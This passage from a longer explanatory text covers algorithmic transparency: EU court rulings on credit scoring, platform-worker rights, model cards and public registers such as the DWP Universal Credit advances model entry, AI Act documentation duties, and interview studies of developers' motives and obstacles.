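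The applicant's right to her data and their source therefore doesn't depend on how automated the decision was, but her right to know the logic may. If it does, she could lose that right whenever a loan officer signs off on a score. The EU Court of Justice made this less likely in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The bank's model would probably fall under Article 22 if the officer accepts every score, but might not if the officer really weighs each case. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a company has to disclose about the logic.

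### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, notes that her credit score was good, so knowing the score made the refusal harder to understand.

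Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
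- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information's accuracy.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard because it is not sufficiently concise or intelligible. The Court instead suggested what amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

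The bank in the loan example could give the applicant such an explanation and tell her that it used her income and payment record. She would understand this more easily than a formula, but she would find it harder to verify, and the expert in Vienna had been trying to make verification possible. With a formula and a set of values, somebody with the right skills could at least recalculate the score.

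The Court ruled that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Platform workers

An algorithm may make decisions about couriers and drivers who work through apps many times a day, such as assigning jobs, setting pay or suspending accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires platforms to tell these workers in writing which automated systems monitor them or make or support decisions about them. For the decision systems, platforms must also disclose the kinds of data and main parameters used, and how important each parameter is relative to the others. The directive therefore reaches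 the fourth level of disclosure. It also covers systems that only support a human decision, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover. Self-employed workers have these rights too.

Platforms must also inform workers' representatives, and the authorities if they ask. A courier sees only his own jobs, but a union can compare hundreds of couriers and notice if the stated parameters don't match what happens to them.

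Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Because a directive binds states rather than private companies, couriers generally can't enforce it directly against a platform. In a country that missed the deadline, they have to rely on the GDPR and existing national rules.

### Gaming, secrecy, privacy and overload

Developers often worry that people will use disclosed information to trick the system. In an example from *Transparency and Accountability*, applicants who know that a credit model uses their account balance might move money into the account for a few days. According to the chapter, the risk depends on the input. If the model rewards people for paying their debts on time, an applicant who games it by paying on time is doing what the bank wants. Inputs that only correlate with the outcome, such as particular words in spam emails, are much easier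 to fake.

Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either, since people can learn a lot about a model by trying different inputs. They also act on guesses. Eslami and colleagues cite research on teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed the algorithm favoured commercial words. The risk of gaming is still some reason to withhold exact weights and thresholds, especially in fraud detection, where fraudsters have the most to gain from these details. But it is very little reason to avoid telling an applicant that a model exists or showing her the payment record it used.

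The trade-secret objection also gets stronger at the more detailed levels. Under EU law, a trade secret must be generally unknown in its field and have commercial value because of that. A bank can hardly claim that its use of income and missed payments is a trade secret, but it might be able to claim that its formula is. Since the 2025 judgment, a company in the EU can't simply refuse disclosure, but it can delay it. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

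Showing people their own data raises few privacy problems, provided that the organisation checks who is asking. Privacy becomes an obstacle when other people's data would help to test a decision, as with the year of scores that the expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to release. An authority can examine such data without passing it on, and the GDPR binds its staff to professional secrecy. The applicant then has to rely on the authority having the time and skill to examine the data.

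The most serious practical objection to disclosing inputs is that it can overload people with information and even hide what matters. At the time of Eslami's study, Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose posts, too many for anyone to read. Felzmann and colleagues note that people can download the data Google and Facebook hold about them, but that the files may be too large and badly formatted to use.

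The usual answer is a short summary, with the full record available on request. For the loan applicant, the summary could list the few inputs that affected her score most and link to the rest. But whoever writes the summary may leave out the embarrassing parts. Felzmann and colleagues found this pattern in Google's privacy policy, which described in detail the data Google collected but explained their use only in vague terms about improving the service.

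### When people have no grounds to trust the provider

Felzmann and colleagues make a more general argument against relying on disclosure. In their view, the GDPR's transparency rules are based on the idea of an independent individual who reads the information, weighs it and makes a choice. Real users may lack the skill to interpret what they read, or have no realistic alternative. Somebody whose phone, email and home devices all come from one company can't easily refuse one part of the package, however clearly the company describes it.

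Felzmann and colleagues also argue that people judge a disclosure by who makes it. Releasing information can signal that a company is willing to answer for what it does, but a company can also stage openness to look good. To tell the difference, people need evidence from outside the disclosure, such as whether the company has been truthful in the past, whether it has exploited people who depended on it, and whether anybody can hold it to account. Without effective regulation, they write, users have to work this out themselves.

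This argument applies more to some of the bank's disclosures than to others. The applicant can correct a mistaken payment record without trusting the bank, because the credit bureau can confirm what the record contains. She can check every item on the bank's list in a similar way, but she can't check whether the list is complete. If the bank also used her postcode and didn't list it, only somebody with access to the bank's systems could find the omission.

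## Documenting the system for others to check

Supporters of documentation think most cases are like the unlisted postcode, which an auditor could find but the applicant couldn't. Most people can't or won't inspect a system, so developers should write down how they built and tested it for people who can check it for them, such as auditors, regulators, journalists and organisations thinking of buying it.

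Members of the public tend to agree once they have thought about it. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for a British government advisory body, 32 people spent four weeks discussing algorithms used in parking, recruitment and policing. They wanted organisations to publish everything, but expected to read it only if they had a problem. They assumed that journalists and researchers would examine it and raise any concerns. They ranked technical details last among ten kinds of information.

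Some faults are also invisible to the people they harm. If the bank's model is unfair to self-employed applicants, each of them sees only their own refusal, which seems plausible. An auditor who found the pattern could help even people who never complained or never knew that a model had scored them.

But a regulator who reads that a bank never tested its model on self-employed applicants still has to act on it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it, and they list ten limits of transparency. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power, so evidence of a fault has no effect when nobody can make the organisation respond. Another is that systems change, so last year's record may describe a model that the bank has since replaced. *Transparent to whom* adds that algorithms can't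 be held accountable without a critical audience. These criticisms apply to every kind of transparency, but most of all to documentation, because a record doesn't help the applicant until somebody else acts on it.

### Datasheets, model cards, FactSheets and registers

Developers often reuse data and models that they didn't make and may know little about. From 2018, researchers proposed several standard forms for passing on the missing information, and governments later adapted the idea for public registers.

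| Form | Subject | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why somebody created it, who paid for it, how they collected the data, what it contains, which uses to avoid |
| Model card | A trained model | Developer, version, intended use, test results, limitations, where to send questions |
| FactSheet | An AI service, which may combine several models | Purpose, performance, safety, security, history |
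| Register entry | A system in use at a particular organisation | Who is responsible, why they use it, what staff decide, data, risks, how to appeal |

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reproduces some datasheet questions, including whether there are obvious tasks for which nobody should use the data. A datasheet for the bank's training data should mention that the data cover only people who received a loan.

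*MetaGAI* (2026) traces the model card to a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, and also describes later "data cards" for datasets. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups. For example, a credit model might be right about 95% of employees but only 70% of self-employed applicants. If one applicant in five is self-employed, the model's overall accuracy is 90%, and a loan officer who saw only that figure would not know that the model is less accurate for self-employed people.

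IBM's researchers modelled FactSheets on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets certain standards, so FactSheets are mainly for buyers. A bank choosing between two credit-scoring services could compare their FactSheets before signing a contract.

Register entries differ from the other forms because they describe a system where it is in use. Someone writing a model card may not know who will use the model, so they can't name the person responsible for a decision or explain how to appeal. The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. It has a short summary for general readers and a longer set of fields for specialists. The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, which includes a field for the legal basis of each system.

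### A British register entry

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a request is to be fraudulent. DWP's register entry for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, dates from December 2025.

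A claimant can learn from it what happens if the model marks her request as high risk. An employee reviews the request and decides whether to approve the advance. DWP doesn't give the employee the risk rating or reveal that the model flagged the request, and it mixes in other requests for comparison. If the employee approves the advance, it is typically delayed by one day. If not, the claimant can appeal in the usual way or make another request.

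She can't find out what data about her the model uses, check whether it is correct or object to any of it, because the entry describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics". The field for a contact email is empty. The employee doesn't know where the request came from, so can't tell her whether the model picked her.

DWP withheld 17 fields under the law-enforcement exemption in Britain's freedom of information law. They include the training data, how representative those data are, the organisations' data-sharing agreements, how often DWP uses the model, and even the model's name. DWP has a case for hiding the exact inputs from fraudsters, but it is hard to see how knowing the number of requests scored would help anyone commit fraud. Other fields contain text that doesn't answer the question. Under "risks and mitigations", DWP repeats its view that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination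 and names no risks.

The entry links to a separate document with the evidence for that view. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group's requests to an employee and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning the employee refused the advance. On both measures, a value of 1 means that the two groups had the same rate.

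| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have a request referred, and employees refused about the same share of those requests as they did for UK nationals. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to be referred and then approved, which means that the model had delayed them for nothing. For people aged 55 to 65 the disparity is larger than 2.80, because a smaller share of their referrals were correct. If p is the share of correct referrals among people aged 35 to 44, the ratio is:

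$$2.80\times\frac{1-0.58p}{1-p}$$

With p at 30%, for example, it would be 3.3. The assessment contains ratios but not the underlying rates, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure.

DWP concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model because a person makes every decision and the delays are short, but it also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities. DWP's register entry, published five months later, mentions neither the disparities nor this promise. Neither document covers race, sex or disability. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP measured, because too few of the claimants the model referred had answered the department's optional equality questions.

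Even the main performance claim takes some work to interpret. DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the figure could not be higher than 2, because half the sample would be high-risk requests, the kind the model refers. Presumably DWP sampled the same percentage of each group, or weighted the results. Few claimants would notice the discrepancy, though a statistician could raise it with the department.

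Specialists have done most of the checking. DWP at first withheld the fairness analysis, arguing that fraudsters might learn how the model operates. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised that decision. DWP later published the analysis, and Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a critic who used it to question whether the model is necessary and proportionate. The campaign group Big Brother Watch took the department to court and obtained further information.

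### How complete the records are

Organisations published few transparency records in the UK until the government required them. In May 2025, the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The other six came from the first two and a half years, when the register was voluntary. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

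No full count of the systems in use exists for comparison. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, ministries had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. This excludes tools they adopted later or failed to identify, and tools used by the many public bodies attached to ministries. When a member of parliament asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister, Murray (2026, *Government Departments*), pointed to the ATRS, which covers only tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions.

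DWP's case shows how uncertain the total is. In July 2025 it described the advances model as its only machine-learning model in live use "at scale". Big Brother Watch lists further models for detecting claimants with too much in savings, long stays abroad, wrong housing costs or an undeclared partner. Both accounts could be true if the other models were still running on a small scale. The entry for the advances model also came late, at least 20 months after DWP began scoring requests with it.

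Researchers have studied model cards more closely, mainly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and required computing power. About 60% listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's behaviour. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also found that cards covered technical construction much more than safety or ethics, but unlike *AI Transparency Atlas* it found very little information on performance. The two papers used different collections of cards and scored them differently, which may explain the disagreement.

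*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. The largest gaps included training datasets, limitations and safety information. Models with an accompanying research paper and a named dataset had better records, perhaps because their developers had already written the information down for another purpose.

A complete model card can still be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claim and the performance others get when they use the model. This evidence comes from models that developers release for others to build on. A bank normally keeps the record of its own credit model private, so that record could be much better or much worse than a typical public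 card.

### Whether people read and understand them

Researchers have studied the documents far more than the people who read them. *MetaGAI* cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues, who found that interactive model cards gave users a better understanding of how a model behaves. The evidence on public registers is mostly about what people expect to do. Participants in the BritainThinks study thought that few members of the public would know to look for a record, and that a letter or sign where people encounter the algorithm would do more to inform them.

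In March 2026, the Government Digital Service reported that it had evaluated how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust. Its summary gives no results and describes the method as an analysis of the published records. A better test would be to give a claimant and a welfare adviser the entry for the advances model and see whether either could explain how to challenge a decision.

### Documentation duties in the EU AI Act

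The AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must prepare this documentation before putting the system on the market and make it available to the authorities. The documentation covers the system's design, data, testing and risk management.

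The provider must also give instructions for use to any organisation that deploys the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a page with the text as amended in July 2026, the instructions must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that the provider measured, and known circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
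- its performance for particular groups, "when appropriate"
- information that helps people to interpret the output, and measures for human oversight

The loan officer could get an error rate from this document, and perhaps a separate one for self-employed applicants. The applicant receives neither document, so she has to rely on the officer, the regulator or her right to an explanation under Article 86.

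As of December 2026, these duties don't apply to anyone yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

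The Act also requires providers to register high-risk systems in a public EU database. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* notes that this duty formally applied from 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027, which leaves providers with nowhere to register until then.

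A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though it falls into an Annex III category, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed that these providers no longer have to register. In *AI Omnibus*, the digital rights network EDRi and other signatories of a joint letter objected that companies could then avoid public notice based on their own assessment. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that lawmakers kept the registration duty but simplified it. The public entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons for deciding that the system isn't high-risk, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

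### Developers who judge their own systems

All of these documents come from the developer or the organisation that uses the system, and both have an interest in a favourable account. O'Shaughnessy lists several problems with letting developers also judge the record and decide what to do about it: developers have a conflict of interest, nobody outside can force a change, and the people the system affects have no say.

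DWP's fairness assessment illustrates the conflict of interest. The department defined a "good" outcome as one in which the two measures agree, so that a group with fewer referrals also has a lower share of correct ones. Couples passed this test because their requests were 0.83 times as likely as single people's to be referred, and those referrals were 0.24 times as likely to be correct. DWP published the conclusion that the model was working effectively. An independent auditor would probably have asked why the model referred couples almost as often as single people when its referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often.

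Supporters of documentation reply that mandatory fields and outside audits make self-serving accounts harder to sustain. The British register gives some support to the claim about mandatory fields. Organisations published far more records once they had to, and anyone can use DWP's ratios to dispute its conclusion about couples. But DWP withheld 17 fields, so a mandatory form doesn't guarantee an answer. Regulators would need to see the withheld answers and reject entries that leave a question unanswered without good reason.

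Organisations can also separate the people who check a model from those who build it. In guidance on model risk described by O'Shaughnessy in 2023, US financial regulators asked banks to arrange "effective challenge" by independent teams with the expertise to find faults and enough influence to get them corrected. Such a team can see everything, including data that the bank couldn't publish. But it still works for the bank, and an applicant can't know whether it objected to anything.

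The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. Within Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor before they go on the market, so the provider of a credit model checks its own compliance. Authorities can demand the documents later, and the Omnibus lets equality bodies obtain them through the authority that supervises the market. A competent body with some power can therefore check the documents, but only after the system is in use and if the authority has the staff to read them.

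An auditor who has only the developer's documents can find gaps and contradictions but may miss a false figure. To check a credit model's accuracy, the auditor needs to run it on suitable cases or at least see the individual test results. Some legislators have gone further than the EU in opening systems to this kind of check. O'Shaughnessy discusses an Idaho law that requires broad transparency about the models and data behind tools for assessing defendants before trial. The law also opens the records that developers used to build and validate those tools to public inspection. A bank would have good privacy reasons to refuse the public that much access to borrowers' records, but it could still let a regulator test the model in confidence.

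## What developers expect transparency to deliver

Developers do most of the work of producing explanations, disclosures and model records, and what they produce depends on what they hope to gain. At the bank, a data scientist may want to know why the model gives some applicants strange scores, while a product manager wants loan officers to accept the scores and a compliance manager wants to be ready for the regulator.

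Since 2016, researchers have been asking developers what they expect transparency to achieve. Most of the answers concern five purposes, and the bank's developers might produce quite different things depending on which purpose they have in mind.

| Purpose | What the bank's developers might produce | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Shapley values for applicants with suspicious scores | Data scientists |
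| Trust and adoption | A short account of how the model works and how often it is right | Loan officers and managers |
| Legal compliance | Audit records and notices of refusal | Auditors, regulators, applicants |
| Clear limits | A warning that the model is less accurate for self-employed people | Loan officers |
| Good interface design | A screen that shows each score next to the reasons for it | Loan officers |

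### Debugging

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 30 people on how their organisations used explanations of models. Engineers were by far the most common readers of these explanations, and they mostly wanted to check that a model relied on sensible inputs before releasing it. At one company developing software to recognise drivers' facial expressions, the smile detector relied on the mouth, as the engineers expected. The detector for raised cheeks also relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile.

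Another company explained credit models for financial institutions. Risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before a model launched, and the staff who made lending decisions could see them too. Customer-support teams could use them to answer questions. Borrowers didn't see the explanations, but the company hoped they eventually would.

Bhatt and colleagues heard several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. The explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental pattern. Such a conflict can help an engineer find a fault but may only confuse a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which earlier customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was slow and kept returning the same few unusual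 drivers, because they influenced everybody's result.

In the Mozilla study by Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 48 developers ranked 12 motives for working on transparency. Debugging models was again a main motive, along with making them more accurate. The developers cited audits and legal compliance least.

Developers sometimes need information from other people to debug a model. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), a study of machine learning in government, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns spoke to a police modeller who was trying to predict where human trafficking would occur. After a tip-off, officers had begun investigating car washes, so nearly all the recorded cases came from car washes and the model predicted trafficking there. A feature attribution could have shown that the model gave weight to car washes, but only somebody who knew about the tip-off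 could explain why.

### Trust and adoption

Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sectors of five countries. Many wanted transparency to win over their own managers and colleagues. At two tax agencies, the teams could build neural networks but often chose simpler methods, because their colleagues were more willing to accept a system once someone had explained its logic. Some of these simpler systems were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees and are still hard to follow in detail.

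A police contractor building a score for the risk of knife crime among gang members cut the number of variables from 18,000 to 8. He and the police had agreed beforehand on a target accuracy of about 75%, so that he wouldn't have to keep adding variables for small gains.

The information that persuades managers can also mislead them. One modeller predicted car accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. Senior managers were impressed that the model seemed almost 100% accurate, but a model that never predicted a crash would have achieved that too. When this model predicted a crash, it was right only 20% of the time. The modeller thought people would understand "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow" much better.

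Developers of newer systems also hope to gain users' trust. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents based on language models divide up a task. One thought users needed a clear account of how the system works and of its advantages and disadvantages. Another had tried showing users a confidence estimate for each reply, and considered letting them hide replies below a chosen level. Hiding low-confidence replies could reduce how often people follow the system, so a team that judged success by usage might count a useful feature as a failure.

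Some developers expect transparency to do harm. One respondent to Mozilla's survey warned that giving affected people more information "could actually lead to less trust". Obie, Ukwella and colleagues (2023) interviewed five software developers for *Towards an Understanding of Developers' Perceptions of Transparency in Software Development*. All five called transparency a fundamental value, but one said that developers sometimes have to hide things from a client because the scope of a project keeps changing.

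The analytics lead at a tax agency told auditors what the model was predicting and for which kind of business, but not why it had picked a particular one. He worried that they would otherwise follow their own idea of how the model worked instead of its results. The British welfare department similarly hides risk ratings from the employees who review advance requests. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017), an earlier paper on the same interviews, notes that most of the concern about gaming was precautionary, as few interviewees had seen it happen with a system in use.

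### Compliance and audit

How much developers care about compliance depends on their industry. Bhatt and colleagues also interviewed about 20 data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. Those at financial companies had to get every model past an internal audit. They hoped explanations would help show whether a model was sound, for example by revealing that a tiny change in an applicant's data caused a large change in the score. One company also wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions.

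Compliance was a much weaker motive in Mozilla's survey, which covered many industries. One interviewee said management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Mozilla published the study in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so compliance might rank higher today.

For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies. The companies usually relied on documentation to be transparent about how a system was developed, and some also carried out audits. The records mainly covered the code, such as who had changed it, when and why, and could help a company trace a fault to a particular decision. Unlike a model card, they were not meant to tell outsiders what the system was for or where it performed badly.

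Strict rules may discourage developers from thinking about ethics themselves. The head of development at a healthcare company told Vakkuri and colleagues that the team thought less about ethics because the regulations were already clear. Such a team might produce all the required documentation without asking whether a patient or doctor could use it.

### Limits and interfaces

Two of Naik and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers to be clearer about what a system can't do. One said that users don't know a tool's capabilities or limits. The other pointed out that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. For the loan officer, a sentence about the model's limits for self-employed applicants might be more useful than a detailed explanation of each score, but the developers could write it only if they had tested the model on those applicants separately.

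Other interviewees thought of transparency mainly as interface design. One suggested displaying the agents' messages as a group chat if the agents worked by conversation, or as a diagram if they followed a business process. Another objected that a chat is not necessarily the best way to show people what agents did, even if the agents talk to each other.

In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) also describe designers who equated transparency with clear communication and a good user experience. To show how much the meaning can vary, one designer gave the example of Amazon, which he considered very transparent about where a customer's order is but not about the environmental effects of the purchase.

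The practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) wanted explanations to be both simple and faithful to the model. A product manager in finance said these aims conflict, because designers have to take shortcuts to reach ordinary users, which makes the message less transparent. The practitioners also disagreed about what an explanation was, and 73% were not very satisfied with the methods they had.

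### The IEEE transparency levels

Schor and colleagues studied whether developers would accept a formal transparency standard, IEEE 7001, whose draft Winfield and colleagues described. They focused on its six levels of transparency for users. From September to December 2021 they surveyed 40 people who designed, built or managed automated systems, and interviewed 22 of them. The systems included tools for predicting blood glucose, interpreting soil analyses and moderating content.

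The table applies the levels to the loan example and gives the number of respondents who thought each would be difficult to provide.

| Level | What users get | What it might mean at the bank | Called it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | A decision and nothing else | Not asked |
| 1 | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles | A web page on how the bank scores applications | 6 of 32 |
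| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator for trying out different incomes | 16 of 32 |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity | "Missed payments lowered your score." | 11 of 31 |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of its activity in a given situation | An answer to "What if I had no missed payments?" | 12 of 31 |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An assistant that explains the application as it proceeds | 26 of 32 |

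According to the standard, each level is usually harder to achieve than the one before. The respondents agreed that Level 1 was the easiest and Level 5 the hardest, but more of them called Level 2 difficult than called Level 3 or 4 difficult. That is plausible for the bank, because building a realistic simulator could take more work than generating one sentence from a score.

Of the 36 people who answered a general question about transparency for users, 30 agreed that designing for it was important, four were neutral and two somewhat disagreed. Twenty-three of 36 thought it was difficult. But only 14 of the 40 respondents said they were likely to provide Level 4 transparency in future, and only 10 said so for each of Levels 2, 3 and 5.

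Each interviewee discussed one level and one of two invented cases from the standard. In one case, a video website wants to tell video makers how it decides which content can earn money. In the other, a loan company wants to explain its credit decisions to applicants. The standard recommends Levels 1 to 3 for both cases, so the researchers asked only about those levels. Of the 22 interviewees, four found their level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

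The 11 people who discussed the loan company all thought something was missing or unsuitable. The product manager in finance considered Level 1 and wanted applicants to learn "the next steps, how to improve my credit scoring". Without these, he said, the information was just the company justifying itself. Researchers make the same point about recourse, and a counterfactual explanation would partly meet this need. Level 4 might also do so, but the standard didn't recommend it for this case.

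A software engineer with 30 years' experience imagined a malicious colleague who complied fully with Level 1 but chose the most offensive of three or four true reasons to give a refused applicant. Another interviewee called Level 3 pointless because the explanation would arrive only after people had handed over their personal data. He preferred Level 2, which would let people learn about the system beforehand. But a designer who was shown Level 2 saw no point in building a simulator for applicants.

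Many also found the levels too vague to put into practice. The levels were meant to be measurable and testable, but the engineer couldn't tell whether a system provided "accessible information" without knowing who its users were, what they needed to know and how they preferred to learn it. Schor and colleagues acknowledge that standards are not design manuals, but the bank's auditor would have the same trouble deciding whether the web page was good enough for Level 1.

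The low approval may therefore partly reflect the wording. The interviewees judged a phrase on a slide, and some might have liked a well-made example. The results also don't show which level suits which case, because only three or four people discussed each combination of level and case.

### Whether end users need transparency yet

One developer told Naik and colleagues that multi-agent systems were at too early a stage for broad transparency to users, and that developers should see their inner workings first. Naik and colleagues attribute similar views to two others, but one wanted summaries for users and the other wanted records that both users and developers could search. The three seem to disagree more about how much detail users need than about whether users should get any information.

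The developers Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed saw little reason to give users technical details. One, who made software for paper mills, said that workers on the factory floor didn't need to know what happened inside it. Vakkuri and colleagues find it inconsistent that the developers left it to users to judge the software's suggestions critically, yet believed those users could not benefit from knowing how it worked. One interviewee admitted that he didn't know how much trouble users would have with uncertain information, because he hadn't really spoken to them.

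One developer of multi-agent systems described a "catch-22". He thought transparency was essential for trust and for making a system part of a business's operations. But a company considering a new system first wants proof that it works, and asks for transparency only once it relies on the system. Developers therefore have little reason to build transparency in at the start, when this would be easiest, although the lack of it may later stop customers from trusting the system.

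The demand for proof that a system works overlaps with the demand for transparency more than the catch-22 suggests. Proof that a credit model works consists of test results, which belong in its documentation. A bank that asked for separate results for different groups of applicants before buying the model would already be asking for transparency. The catch-22 also applies only to organisations that can decide whether to adopt a system. Applicants who are refused credit have no say in that decision, so developers who wait for customers to ask for transparency may never consider what those applicants need.

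In practice, developers often work on transparency after something has gone wrong. Veale and colleagues describe a tax agency whose new model flagged deductions that the law didn't allow but that the agency had often accepted by mistake in earlier years. Many people phoned to complain, so the agency had to build a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each caller. These complaints depended on people noticing that they had lost a deduction, and a job applicant who never hears back has no comparable sign of a problem.

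Even developers with a special interest in transparency seem to do little for affected people. When Mozilla's researchers asked developers what information they currently gave affected people, the only answer was that these people generally can't debug a system. None of the 26 participants in that part of the survey described giving anything to watchdogs such as journalists and campaign groups.

### Who took part

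All of these studies are small, and most of the researchers recruited people through their own contacts or from organisations interested in the subject. Schor and colleagues relied partly on the lead author's professional network, and most of their participants worked in France or elsewhere in Europe. Many of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Mozilla looked for developers with experience of transparency, and only 19 of its 52 survey respondents finished the questionnaire. Naik and colleagues interviewed people at a single company, and smaller developers may lack its resources.

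The percentages are therefore weak evidence about developers in general. Even if Schor and colleagues had chosen their 36 respondents at random, 30 positive answers would be consistent with about 68% to 92% of all developers considering transparency important. The real uncertainty is larger because people who care about the subject are more likely to answer a survey about it.

This bias makes the unfavourable results more convincing. If developers who volunteer to discuss transparency rarely provide it to affected people, other developers probably don't provide it more often. The interviews are also good evidence that certain motives exist and of the reasoning behind them. For example, a survey of opinions about transparency probably wouldn't have uncovered the tax agencies' choice of simpler models.

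Comparing the studies over time is harder. Veale and colleagues spoke to public servants and their contractors in 2016, and Naik and colleagues spoke to people building experimental tools at a technology company a decade later. Any greater focus on debugging in the second group may reflect their jobs rather than a change in developers' attitudes.

### Obstacles

Lack of time was the obstacle that Schor and colleagues' respondents mentioned most often when asked about providing the IEEE levels.

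| Obstacle | Respondents (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 24 (60%) |
| Conflict with other priorities | 18 |
| Lack of design tools and methods | 13 |
| Difficulty of defining terms such as "transparency" | 12 |
| Lack of awareness in teams | 9 |
| Lack of money | 9 |
| Lack of awareness among managers | 8 |

The first two obstacles depend on what managers want. Some interviewees struggled to make a case for transparency because they had no clear measure of its benefits. At the bank, a product manager can easily count how many applications the model processes in a day, but not how many rejected applicants understood the reason. Many developers also lack the authority to insist on transparency. In Mozilla's survey, 21 of 52 respondents could only advise on decisions about AI, while the other 31 could veto them.

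Responsibility for transparency is often unclear. Three participants in Schor and colleagues' study doubted that it was part of their role, and one suggested leaving it to the interface designer, perhaps with the product manager. Seven said they had never thought about transparency before.

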